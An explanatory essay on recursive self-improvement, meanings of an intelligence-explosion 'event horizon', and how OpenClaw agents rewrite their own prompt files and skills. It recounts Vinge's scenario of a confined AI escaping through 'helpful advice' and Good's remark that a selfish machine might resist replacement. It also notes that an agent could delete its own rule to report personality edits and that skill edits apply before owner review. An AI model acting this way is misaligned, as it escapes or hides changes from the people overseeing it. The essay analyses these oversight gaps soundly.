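# Recursive self-improvement in deployed AI agents and the event horizon of an intelligence explosion

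## What do recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in machine capability that comes from machines improving machines. Recursive self-improvement might lead to an explosion, but it could also stall after a few rounds or keep yielding modest gains for decades. The "event horizon" of an intelligence explosion, a term borrowed from the physics of black holes, refers to a limit or threshold somewhere in that process.

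The ideas of recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion date from the 1950s and 1960s, when no computer could do anything of the sort. By 2026, parts of the process are routine. AI agents edit their own instructions and notes, and AI companies use their current models to help write the code for the next ones. "Recursive self-improvement" can refer to either practice or to some weaker ones, and people seem to disagree about self-improving AI partly because they have different processes in mind.

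### Good's argument

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate this machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

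The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
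3. People designed this machine. A better designer than people can therefore design something better than this machine.
4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but step 4 assumes that each gain makes the next at least as easy to obtain. Even if a machine can design a slightly better successor, we can't infer how much better the successor's own successor will be, or how hard it will be to build.

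In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines on that path would improve forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started, whereas a steady 10% increase for a hundred generations would multiply the starting level nearly 14,000 times. Only the steady path leads to anything like an explosion, even though both contain an endless series of machines that each design a better one.

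In the 1962 essay, Good acknowledged a related problem, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. We would then be left with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work. He thought this unlikely, but an associate editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

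What reason is there to believe the proportionality thesis? Chalmers offered the example of Turing. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, he suggested, and yet Turing's efforts led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. So small differences in designers can make large differences in what they design. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two replies:

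- The example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there for the taking. It tells us little about the hundredth round of improvement. Research in many fields gets harder as it goes on: the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
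- The example runs together intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers.

These replies greatly weaken Chalmers's example, but they weaken the thesis itself less, since it could still be true over the range that matters. Thorstad argues that defenders have not yet met their burden of proof. He does not claim to have shown that an explosion is physically impossible. Some believers in an explosion agree about where the difficulty lies. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the open question is how large the returns are when a system reinvests its cognitive gains in further gains.

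Chalmers also pointed out that the argument needs only an ability that amplifies itself, not a general notion of intelligence. Systems with more of such an ability are proportionately better at building systems with more of it. He suggested programming ability, which is a useful way to think about present-day agents because they are themselves partly programs.

### The parts of a deployed agent

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that acts through tools over many steps and keeps files between sessions. Imagine an assistant that books travel for its owner and keeps notes on how to do it. It has these parts:

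- A base model, which is the trained language model that reads, writes and chooses the next action. Its weights are the numbers learned in training that fix what the model can do. The assistant could book ten thousand trips and the weights would be the same at the end as at the beginning.
- Instructions, the standing text that the model receives at the start of each session. "Ask before spending more than 300 euros" might be one of them.
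- Memory, meaning files that survive from one session to the next. This is where the travel notes live: the owner hates short layovers, one airline's form rejects hyphens in surnames.
- Tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment form.
- Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, often with code. A skill for changing rail tickets might contain a page of directions and a short script that fills in the refund form. An agent can install, edit and share skills.
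- Control code, the software that passes the model's output to the tools, feeds the results back and decides when to stop.

The scaffold is everything on this list except the base model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, prefer the word harness. By their definition, a model counts as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called just once. They also note that people can inspect and edit the harness from outside, and so can the agent. This makes a scaffold edit the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself. When the travel assistant adds a line to its notes, the model receives different text next time and behaves differently, even though its weights haven't changed.

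Another component, the evaluator, often sits outside the agent. It is the test, grader or person that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. For the travel assistant, it might be the airline's confirmation page or the owner's report that the flight went to the wrong airport. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning without a way to measure it.

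### Three things called self-improvement

Researchers use many overlapping terms for self-improvement, such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve. Chen and colleagues complain that this vocabulary lumps together very different goals. For the travel assistant, it helps to separate three kinds of change.

The mildest form of self-improvement is doing a task better after feedback. When the airline's site rejects a booking because the name does not match the passport, the assistant corrects the name and tries again. This fixes the booking but does not change the assistant, which may well make the same mistake next month unless it has a note. Even this modest improvement usually depends on an outside signal, such as the rejection message. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback and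 sometimes make their answers worse by trying.

An agent can also change its own scaffold. After the rejected booking, the assistant writes a note to copy the name from the passport, including middle names, and the next booking goes through on the first try. Changes like this accumulate, and after a year the assistant may be much better at booking travel. But if it always makes notes by adding one line after each failure, its method of learning has not improved.

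Finally, the assistant can improve the procedure that produces its improvements. Suppose it finds that many of its notes contradict each other, so it rewrites its rule for keeping notes. It now tests each new note on a few past bookings and discards the note if it does not help. The new rule improves every later note, including notes on hotels and trains unrelated to the original problem. Only this kind of change is recursive in the strict sense, because it makes the system better at making further improvements.

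The passport note and the new note-keeping rule could be in the same file, so telling them apart requires knowing what the edited text controls.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built a research system around this distinction. Their starting point was the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which a coding agent modifies its own code and an archive keeps the successful versions. Human designers had fixed one step of it. A mechanism that the agent could not edit looked over past results and wrote the instruction about what to change next. The system could still get better at improving itself, because the tests were coding tasks and self-modification is a coding task too. Zhang and colleagues point out that this happy overlap mostly disappears outside coding. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could become a better poet without becoming any better at modifying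 its own code. Booking travel is like poetry in this respect. (Thorstad's complaint about Turing has the same shape: being good at one thing need not make you good at designing things that are good at it.)

A hyperagent avoids the problem by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into a single editable program, so the improvement procedure can itself be improved. Several other things stayed fixed in the main experiments, including the base model, the evaluation, and the rule for choosing which versions to build on. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. A system can therefore be recursive in the strict sense and still be nowhere near an intelligence explosion, because recursion does not determine how much each round of improvement gains.

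Chen and colleagues instead make their main distinction between bounded and open-ended improvement. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator bounded self-refinement, and reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external standard. By these definitions, the hyperagents are a mixed case because their machinery changes but their evaluation does not. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey fall into the bounded category.

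### The scaffold loop and the model-building loop

The word "self" is also ambiguous. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the self is and argues that where we draw the boundaries around a system affects what we can understand about its abilities. If the self is one travel assistant on one person's computer, self-improvement means better notes and skills, but it means something much bigger if the self is a company's whole line of AI models and the systems used to train them.

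In the scaffold loop, an agent changes the software around a model whose weights stay fixed. An edit can take effect in the next session and requires very few resources, and anyone who runs an agent can allow it.

In the model-building loop, AI helps to train its successor. Models might write training code, generate training data, or propose and run experiments. Producing the new base model, which has new weights, takes a training run and a great deal of computing power. Chen and colleagues, following an essay by the AI company Anthropic, describe the endpoint of this process as "closing the loop", when agents design and train their successor models. People still do part of the work, notably choosing which research problems matter.

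If a company uses the old base model to help train a better one, and the travel assistant switches to it, the assistant may immediately improve at tasks its notes don't cover. Some of the notes may become unnecessary. Keeping more notes could not have produced the new model, at least not directly.

Good's argument is mostly about machines building successors, so it is closer to the model-building loop. In 1962 he also wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger".

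The two loops overlap somewhat. A better scaffold can make a coding agent more useful to the people who train models, so gains in one loop can lead to gains in the other. Some methods, called test-time training, also update weights during deployment; Chen and colleagues found 87 papers on them in one part of their search. Still, the distinction matters for interpreting evidence. If an agent doubles its success rate by rewriting its notes, that is not evidence that its maker can train the next model any faster. A company could also automate much of its model-building while every agent it sells stays unchanged after release.

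### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. That leaves "slow" for decades or longer. But many people would call a one-year takeoff fast.

Yudkowsky sketched three possible scenarios. In a "hard takeoff", an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more hardware, and it can reinvest each gain quickly because it does not have to wait for new chip factories. In a gradual version, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, AI systems start with a small share of the world's cognitive work and take on more as they get cheaper. Economic growth speeds up, and people get some chance to react. The growth is still dramatic by ordinary standards, with the world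 economy doubling every month to every year. In a "fizzle", smarter machines turn out not to be worth what they cost, and life carries on much as before.

In the hard takeoff scenario, an AI improves itself, including the low-level algorithms that do its thinking. A travel assistant that edits its notes while its model stays fixed is doing something much more limited.

One can accept Good's conclusion without expecting a fast takeoff. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from machines somewhat smarter than any human to machines far smarter, although he thought a guess of years was not unreasonable. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Good wrongly guessed that a takeoff would begin in 1978, but that error is very little evidence about how long one would last.

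## What does the event horizon of an intelligence explosion mean?

In physics, the event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from behind which no signal, not even light, can ever escape. An astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would feel nothing special on crossing the horizon, although a small black hole would tear the astronaut apart well before that point. A distant observer would never see the crossing, only an image of the astronaut that slowed, reddened and faded. Matter that falls in later affects whether light leaving now will ever escape, so the horizon's position depends on the future, and no measurement in one place over a limited time can establish that a horizon is there.

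A black hole also has a singularity, the extremely dense region at its centre. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down there. It credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, with applying the metaphor to human history. Writers on AI have since used "singularity" and "event horizon", often for the same thing, even though the event horizon is a black hole's boundary and the singularity lies far inside it.

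### How the term reached AI

People used the word "singularity" for technological change before they used it for intelligent machines. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity.

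In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first use of the idea in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. The best-known version came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology.

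He based his argument for a runaway on the speed of simulation. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, and that progress would include the creation of still more intelligent machines.

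In this essay, the horizon is an "opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought "hard" science fiction writers had run into it first, because they try to work out in detail what technology may do. They could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future.

Vinge's 1993 essay does not mention black holes, but five years later he told his critics that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey, by metaphor with the use of "singularity" in general relativity. He had never meant that anything would become infinite. Vinge (2005) made much the same point in notes for a talk, saying that the rules change profoundly and that what comes afterwards is intrinsically less knowable than what came before.

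By then people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim:

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and that we can therefore predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
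- Event horizon. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on them. This will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
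- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and surges to superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the only advocate of the event-horizon school, and put I. J. Good and himself in the intelligence-explosion school. He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer speed past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting what a superhuman mind will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace, which conflicts with the strong intelligence-explosion claim.

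People now use "event horizon" more loosely than this, to mean a limit on prediction (Vinge's sense), a point of no return, or the threshold at which improvement sustains itself. A process could cross any one of these without crossing the others.

### A limit of prediction

Yudkowsky illustrated this school's strong claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example doesn't support absolute unpredictability, because a beginner who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will win. We often know what outcome a capable agent will bring about without knowing what steps it will take.

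To test whether we had crossed a limit of prediction, we could collect forecasts from well-informed people about many aspects of the next five years, then check whether they were much less accurate than earlier five-year forecasts. If they were no better than guesses, that would be good evidence that we had crossed the limit, but we would have to wait five years for it. People might feel at the time that the future had become hard to predict, but that would be weak evidence because people have often felt that way.

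Vinge's descriptions suggest that people at the time could easily miss the event horizon. He wrote in 1993 that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". In 2005 he distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree even afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff could be over in less than 100 hours, with no obvious precursors.

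Another difficulty is that the limit may move. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection of posts from a mailing list for technological optimists called the Extropians, Michael Lorrey argues that the singularity is the horizon of a particular person's view of the future. As people become more capable, they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody reaches it. He suggests that the internet culture of 1998 was already beyond the horizon of someone with very little technology. If Lorrey is right, nobody can truthfully say they have passed their own horizon, although they may have passed someone else's.

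### If nothing can be said about the far side, why say so much?

The mailing-list posts came out of Hanson's attempt to clarify Vinge's concept of the singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that talk about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one version closely. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, but Good was not among them. Vinge replied to each commenter, and two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998.

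Much of the argument was about the word "unknowable". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in a database at Elon University, Vinge said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet he wrote novels about superhuman minds, and his essay discusses how such minds might communicate and whether they could merge and copy parts of themselves. Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped a great many smart people from thinking past a certain point. Some of Vinge's fans even scolded others for trying, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them.

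Nick Bostrom, another commentator, argued that if we could know nothing about the world after the transition, we would have no reason to try to bring it about in one way instead of another.

Vinge said that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that machines could ever match human minds, whereas this group mainly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He then separated a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim, which he still thought very credible, is that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less understandable. He still found the strong claim intuitive, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it.

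Vinge also described how the strong claim could be false. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably only a small part of what goes on inside it. A superhuman might be similar, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by an enormous amount of unconscious work. It would seem to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said such views had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

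He said he speculated because it was fun and because, if the takeoff was soft, thinking about superhumans was "a matter of life and death". He warned that his conjectures were not consistent with one another. The inconsistency is reasonable because he was writing scenarios, and incompatible scenarios help you know what to watch for when you can't predict which one will happen.

I think Hal Finney made the best case for partial knowledge. He used the comparison between humans and insects, which is the one believers in unknowability like most. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but its instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which a person is a large animal to avoid, and that model works quite well. Lice and cockroaches also do well around people without understanding them. We might likewise predict some superhuman behaviour at the level of detail that matters to us, even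 if we couldn't understand most of what superhumans thought.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, mostly accepted the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to timing, which he now considered the central issue. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge thought this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson read the argument about simulation as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two objections. First, progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the human brain ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney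 replied that there might be a threshold below which simulation tools are too primitive to matter much.

The discussion never settled this question. On 16 September Vinge said he was claiming only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would lead to progress that was qualitatively less understandable. He left everything else open, including whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. Hanson conceded ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept.

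I think Hanson won this argument, though Vinge's mild claim is plausible and compatible with making forecasts. That claim describes a gradual loss of visibility, so Hanson's image of a view fading into fog fits it better than a wall or a horizon does.

Vinge had a different objection to "horizon". In a later post in the discussion by Finney and colleagues, he granted that someone who became more than human would see the change as a horizon, because it would keep moving ahead of them. But the word suggested to him that the same person arrives on the other side. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. We could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it would be strange to say the embryo had got past its horizon.

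### A point of no return

Most people remember that nothing comes back out of a black hole. In this sense, an intelligence explosion passes its event horizon once nobody can stop it.

Vinge's 1993 essay also contains this idea. He described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and gave two reasons why he thought people could not prevent or contain it.

The first concerns competition. Every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Even if every government understood the threat and feared it deeply, he thought, progress would continue. If he was right, there was no single moment when people lost the chance to turn back. They would have lost it long before anyone built a superhuman machine, perhaps when computers first became useful.

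The other reason concerns confinement. Vinge imagined a prisoner locked at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the captors. Over several years of the prisoner's time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This argument puts the point of no return much later, at the creation of a system that people can't confine.

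He thought that even if people could not prevent the process, they would have some ability to steer it, because they would start it and could influence the conditions in which it began. He compared this to setting off an avalanche, and conceded that the right nudge might not be clear.

In one of the 1998 posts, Yudkowsky wrote, "We passed the point of no return in 1996." He reasoned that with as much computing power as a human brain and a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. With much less computing power, which a large fraction of the existing internet could supply, it might take ten. He concluded that humanity already had what it needed, even if no other field made any further progress. But this shows at most that people could have built such an intelligence, not that they could no longer avoid doing so.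 He never got the research effort he described, so his prediction also went untested.

We would know that we had crossed this kind of horizon only if a serious attempt to stop failed. If everyone capable of continuing halted, that would show we hadn't crossed it, but a halt by one company would show little because its competitors might carry on. Without a serious attempt, the claim that we can no longer stop is a forecast about what governments and companies would do if they tried. Likewise, the location of a black hole's event horizon depends on things that haven't happened yet, so nobody can find it by inspecting the present. But people's beliefs, unlike an astronaut's, can affect whether they are able to stop, because those who are convinced that stopping is impossible are unlikely to try.

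### A threshold of self-sustaining improvement

In Yudkowsky's scheme, the remaining meaning belongs to the intelligence-explosion school. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. This resembles a chain reaction in uranium, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each split leads to more than one further split on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

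For AI, the natural test of whether improvement sustains itself would be to withhold the human contribution. Suppose a company's researchers contributed no ideas for a year while its AI systems kept designing experiments, running them and training successors. If each round of improvement was at least as large as the last, the process would be sustaining itself. If the gains shrank from round to round, people had been supplying something the process needed. No company is likely to run this experiment in full, but researchers could compare projects with different amounts of human involvement, or trace how much each improvement in AI contributed to the next.

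This makes it the only one of the three meanings on which people could reasonably hope to detect a crossing when it happens or soon after. Detection could still be slow. Starting from 100 improvements, a process with a factor of 0.98 would produce about 82 in its tenth round of descendants, and one with a factor of 1.02 would produce about 122. If each round involved training a new model for several months, the difference would take years to become clear, and real measurements would be noisier than these figures.

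A process past this threshold need not be fast, unpredictable or impossible to stop. Operators bring a nuclear reactor to the threshold on purpose and control it for years. A black hole is therefore a misleading picture of self-sustaining growth. Even if AI improvement is sustaining itself, we would need a further argument to conclude that we can't turn back.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that machines would never get this far. If people couldn't automate the design work behind better hardware, he wrote in 1993, progress in hardware would level off, and we would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. In 1998 he described "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he offered only as a possibility. Under this rule, the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of computing power would improve it by the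 same amount. When he ranked the scenarios that year, he judged a very hard takeoff from networks of many small devices the most likely. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

He also suggested signs to watch for. Repeated disasters in large software projects would point towards Murphy's Counterpoint, although he expected some of those anyway. If engineers turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for their biggest systems, that would be a "powerful clue" in the other direction. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, since developers train them instead of writing them line by line. Other symptoms would be persistent unemployment caused by technology and research organisations that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. These signs of approach would not show that we had already passed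 the threshold.

### Altman's "past the event horizon"

The best-known recent use of the phrase is by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who opened *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He did not define the term, so we will try each meaning in turn.

The sentence doesn't fit the rest of Altman's essay if it is a statement about prediction. He expected systems that could figure out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027. He was vaguer about the 2030s, saying that we don't know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go and that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But near the end he wrote that most of the path ahead is now lit, and that "the dark areas are receding fast". Someone who had just crossed a limit of prediction ought to find the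 future harder to foresee.

Altman also described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when you look forward and flat when you look back. In Yudkowsky's scheme, that is accelerating change. Combining it with an event horizon and a takeoff mixes all three schools, which Yudkowsky complained about in 2007, calling the result "Singularity paste". The three are compatible if Altman means only the core claim of each school, but a strong version of the event-horizon claim would rule out his timetable.

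He probably meant something closer to a point of no return. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was behind us, and that economic value had started a "flywheel" of spending on infrastructure to run AI systems. These are reasons to expect the process to continue, but he gave no argument that nobody could stop it. He also recommended first solving the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This advice makes sense if people can steer the process, whether or not they can also stop it.

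Altman himself made the main qualification about self-sustaining improvement. He wrote that existing tools would help researchers find further insights and build better AI systems, which "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code" but was a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". "Larval" seems fair, since this is some way short of a loop that runs on its own. Altman also mentioned that scientists reported being two or three times more productive with AI. Even if those reports are accurate, they measure how much AI helps people and provide little evidence of whether each gain leads to another as large. His more dramatic remarks were conditional. He said the rate of progress would be very different if AI made it possible to do a decade's research in a year, or if robots could operate the whole supply chain that makes more robots.

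So the opening sentence goes further than the evidence in the essay, and it is also hard to refute. Altman said that the takeoff was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". An astronaut crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would report the same thing, but so would an astronaut nowhere near a black hole. An uneventful present therefore can't count as evidence that we have crossed something.

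When Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable, Vinge felt the attraction of that view. But in 1998 he cautioned Yudkowsky, and partly himself, that many of the most successful ideologies had paired the same two ideas, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes they are true. Altman pairs them too in his essay, writing that the takeoff has already started and that the future "can be vastly better than the present".

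### The excitement over Moltbook

In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, set off another round of such claims. On X, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible thing resembling a science-fiction takeoff that he had seen recently, and Elon Musk wrote that these were the very early stages of the singularity.

Neither of them used the phrase "event horizon", but the same three tests apply. The agents' next posts were hard to predict, as on any busy forum, but the wider future was no less predictable than it had been a week earlier. The agents' owners could disconnect them, so this was not a point of no return. The posts would count as self-sustaining improvement only if they made agents better at producing further improvements, and a large volume of posts is no evidence of that.

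Karpathy soon retreated, calling the site a dumpster fire and advising people against running such agents on their own computers, although he still thought that a network connecting so many capable agents was something new. His two reactions are compatible if the first was about how Moltbook looked. Vinge had anticipated that appearance in 1993, when he wrote that if networking became widespread enough, it might *seem* as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly woken up.

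## How can a deployed agent change its own behaviour?

A deployed agent changes its behaviour by editing text that its base model will read later. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that makes such edits easy. The programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw under another name in November 2025, and Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026.

OpenClaw runs on a computer its owner controls. The owner chooses a base model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, and talks to the agent through a messaging app like WhatsApp or Discord. The agent has tools for handling files, email, web pages and so on, and it keeps running when nobody is talking to it.

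### The files that shape an agent

Each OpenClaw agent has a workspace, a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw puts some of these files into the model's prompt, so a sentence added to one of them becomes a new instruction to the model. The agent can read, edit and extend any of the files in its workspace, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents.

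The layout changes often. These were the main parts in late November 2026, going by OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and the project's other documentation:

| Part | What it holds | When the model sees it | May the agent write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session | Yes, but it should tell the user |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session | Yes |
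| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session | Yes |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner | Yes |
| Daily log | What happened that day | When the agent opens it, usually at the start of a session | Yes |
| Learned skills | Methods the agent has worked out | A catalogue in the prompt; the full text when the agent opens it | Yes, by default without asking |
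| Scheduled check | Notes for a job that runs on a timer | Each time the job runs | Its own notes, during a run |

A new OpenClaw agent gets its personality file from the *SOUL.md template*, which contains instructions to hold opinions, be concise and keep private things out of public spaces. A line near the end, "This file is yours to evolve," permits the agent to rewrite its own personality, provided that it tells the user. But that requirement is in the same file, so an agent that deleted it would no longer have the instruction to report the deletion. An owner who keeps a version history of the workspace could still find the change.

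Owners sometimes want their agent to rewrite SOUL.md, the file that sets its personality. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md パーソナリティガイド*, the Japanese edition of its guide to the file, includes a prompt for owners to paste into the chat, asking the agent to rewrite the file with strong opinions and delete every rule that sounds corporate.

The agent keeps a daily log and occasionally copies whatever seems important into a second file, MEMORY.md. When Bau Lab's agents needed email, they installed a program that connects to Proton Mail, got it working, and recorded the whole setup in their files so that they could repeat it after a restart. Another time, a restart removed software that their browser needed, so they reinstalled it and wrote a start-up script to keep the problem from recurring. These are anecdotes, and the agents seem to have helped build the page that reports them, but they show how an agent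 can change its later behaviour by saving notes and scripts.

### Skills that an agent writes for itself

An OpenClaw skill is a folder with a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes a few scripts. Many skills come from ClawHub, a marketplace where people and agents share them. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub had more than 3,000 skills in February 2026. Installing one means giving a stranger's instructions and code to an agent that can read your email, and some skills have been malicious.

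An agent can also write its own skills, which OpenClaw calls learned skills. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* separates these skills, which hold methods for tasks the user repeats, from memory, which holds facts about the user.

The agent can write or change a learned skill in several ways:

- During a task, it can correct a skill that misled it. After difficult work that the owner is likely to want again, it can save the procedure that succeeded.
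- Once a conversation has used ten rounds of the model, a background run reviews it and saves anything that looks worth keeping.
- The owner can type "/learn", with or without a document or web address for the agent to learn from.

Before saving a skill, OpenClaw checks its name, description and size, and a scanner rejects text with a serious security problem, such as a password. Neither these checks nor the later housekeeping tests whether the skill helps. OpenClaw archives a learned skill after 30 days without use, so a slightly wrong skill that the agent uses every day will stay. It also shortens very long skills, and a separate call to the model compares the old and new versions rule by rule. This comparison protects both good and bad rules from accidental deletion.

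Skill Workshop became more autonomous over 2026:

- In May it was experimental and off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*.
- In June, OpenClaw presented it as a way to get a draft. The agent wrote a proposal, the owner asked for changes, and the skill went live when the owner told the agent to use it.
- In September, owners could run evaluators on a draft before applying it, if they had installed plugins for this, as OpenClaw documented at the time.
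- In early October, learning was on by default, and the background review edited skills directly. An unofficial guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, notes that these direct edits left no earlier version to go back to.
- By late November, edits still took effect at once by default, but OpenClaw saved the previous version each time and the owner could undo the change. Owners could also choose a mode in which background reviews only save drafts for approval. The developers had removed the connection that let plugins evaluate a proposal.

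So by default the owner's check now comes after the change instead of before it. For a skill about rail tickets, the owner can restore the old version in seconds, which reduces the risk, but only if they notice that something is wrong. OpenClaw shows a notification of the change in its control panel, but not in the messaging app unless the owner turns that on.

### The scheduled check

Without a timer, an agent would act only when someone wrote to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described the original timer, which woke the agent every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needed attention. The owner or the agent could put a checklist for it to follow in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. That file was still standard in July 2026, but by November the developers had retired it. The check is now an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt and private notes. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains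 that the agent can update the notes for its own job during a run, but this doesn't give it access to other jobs.

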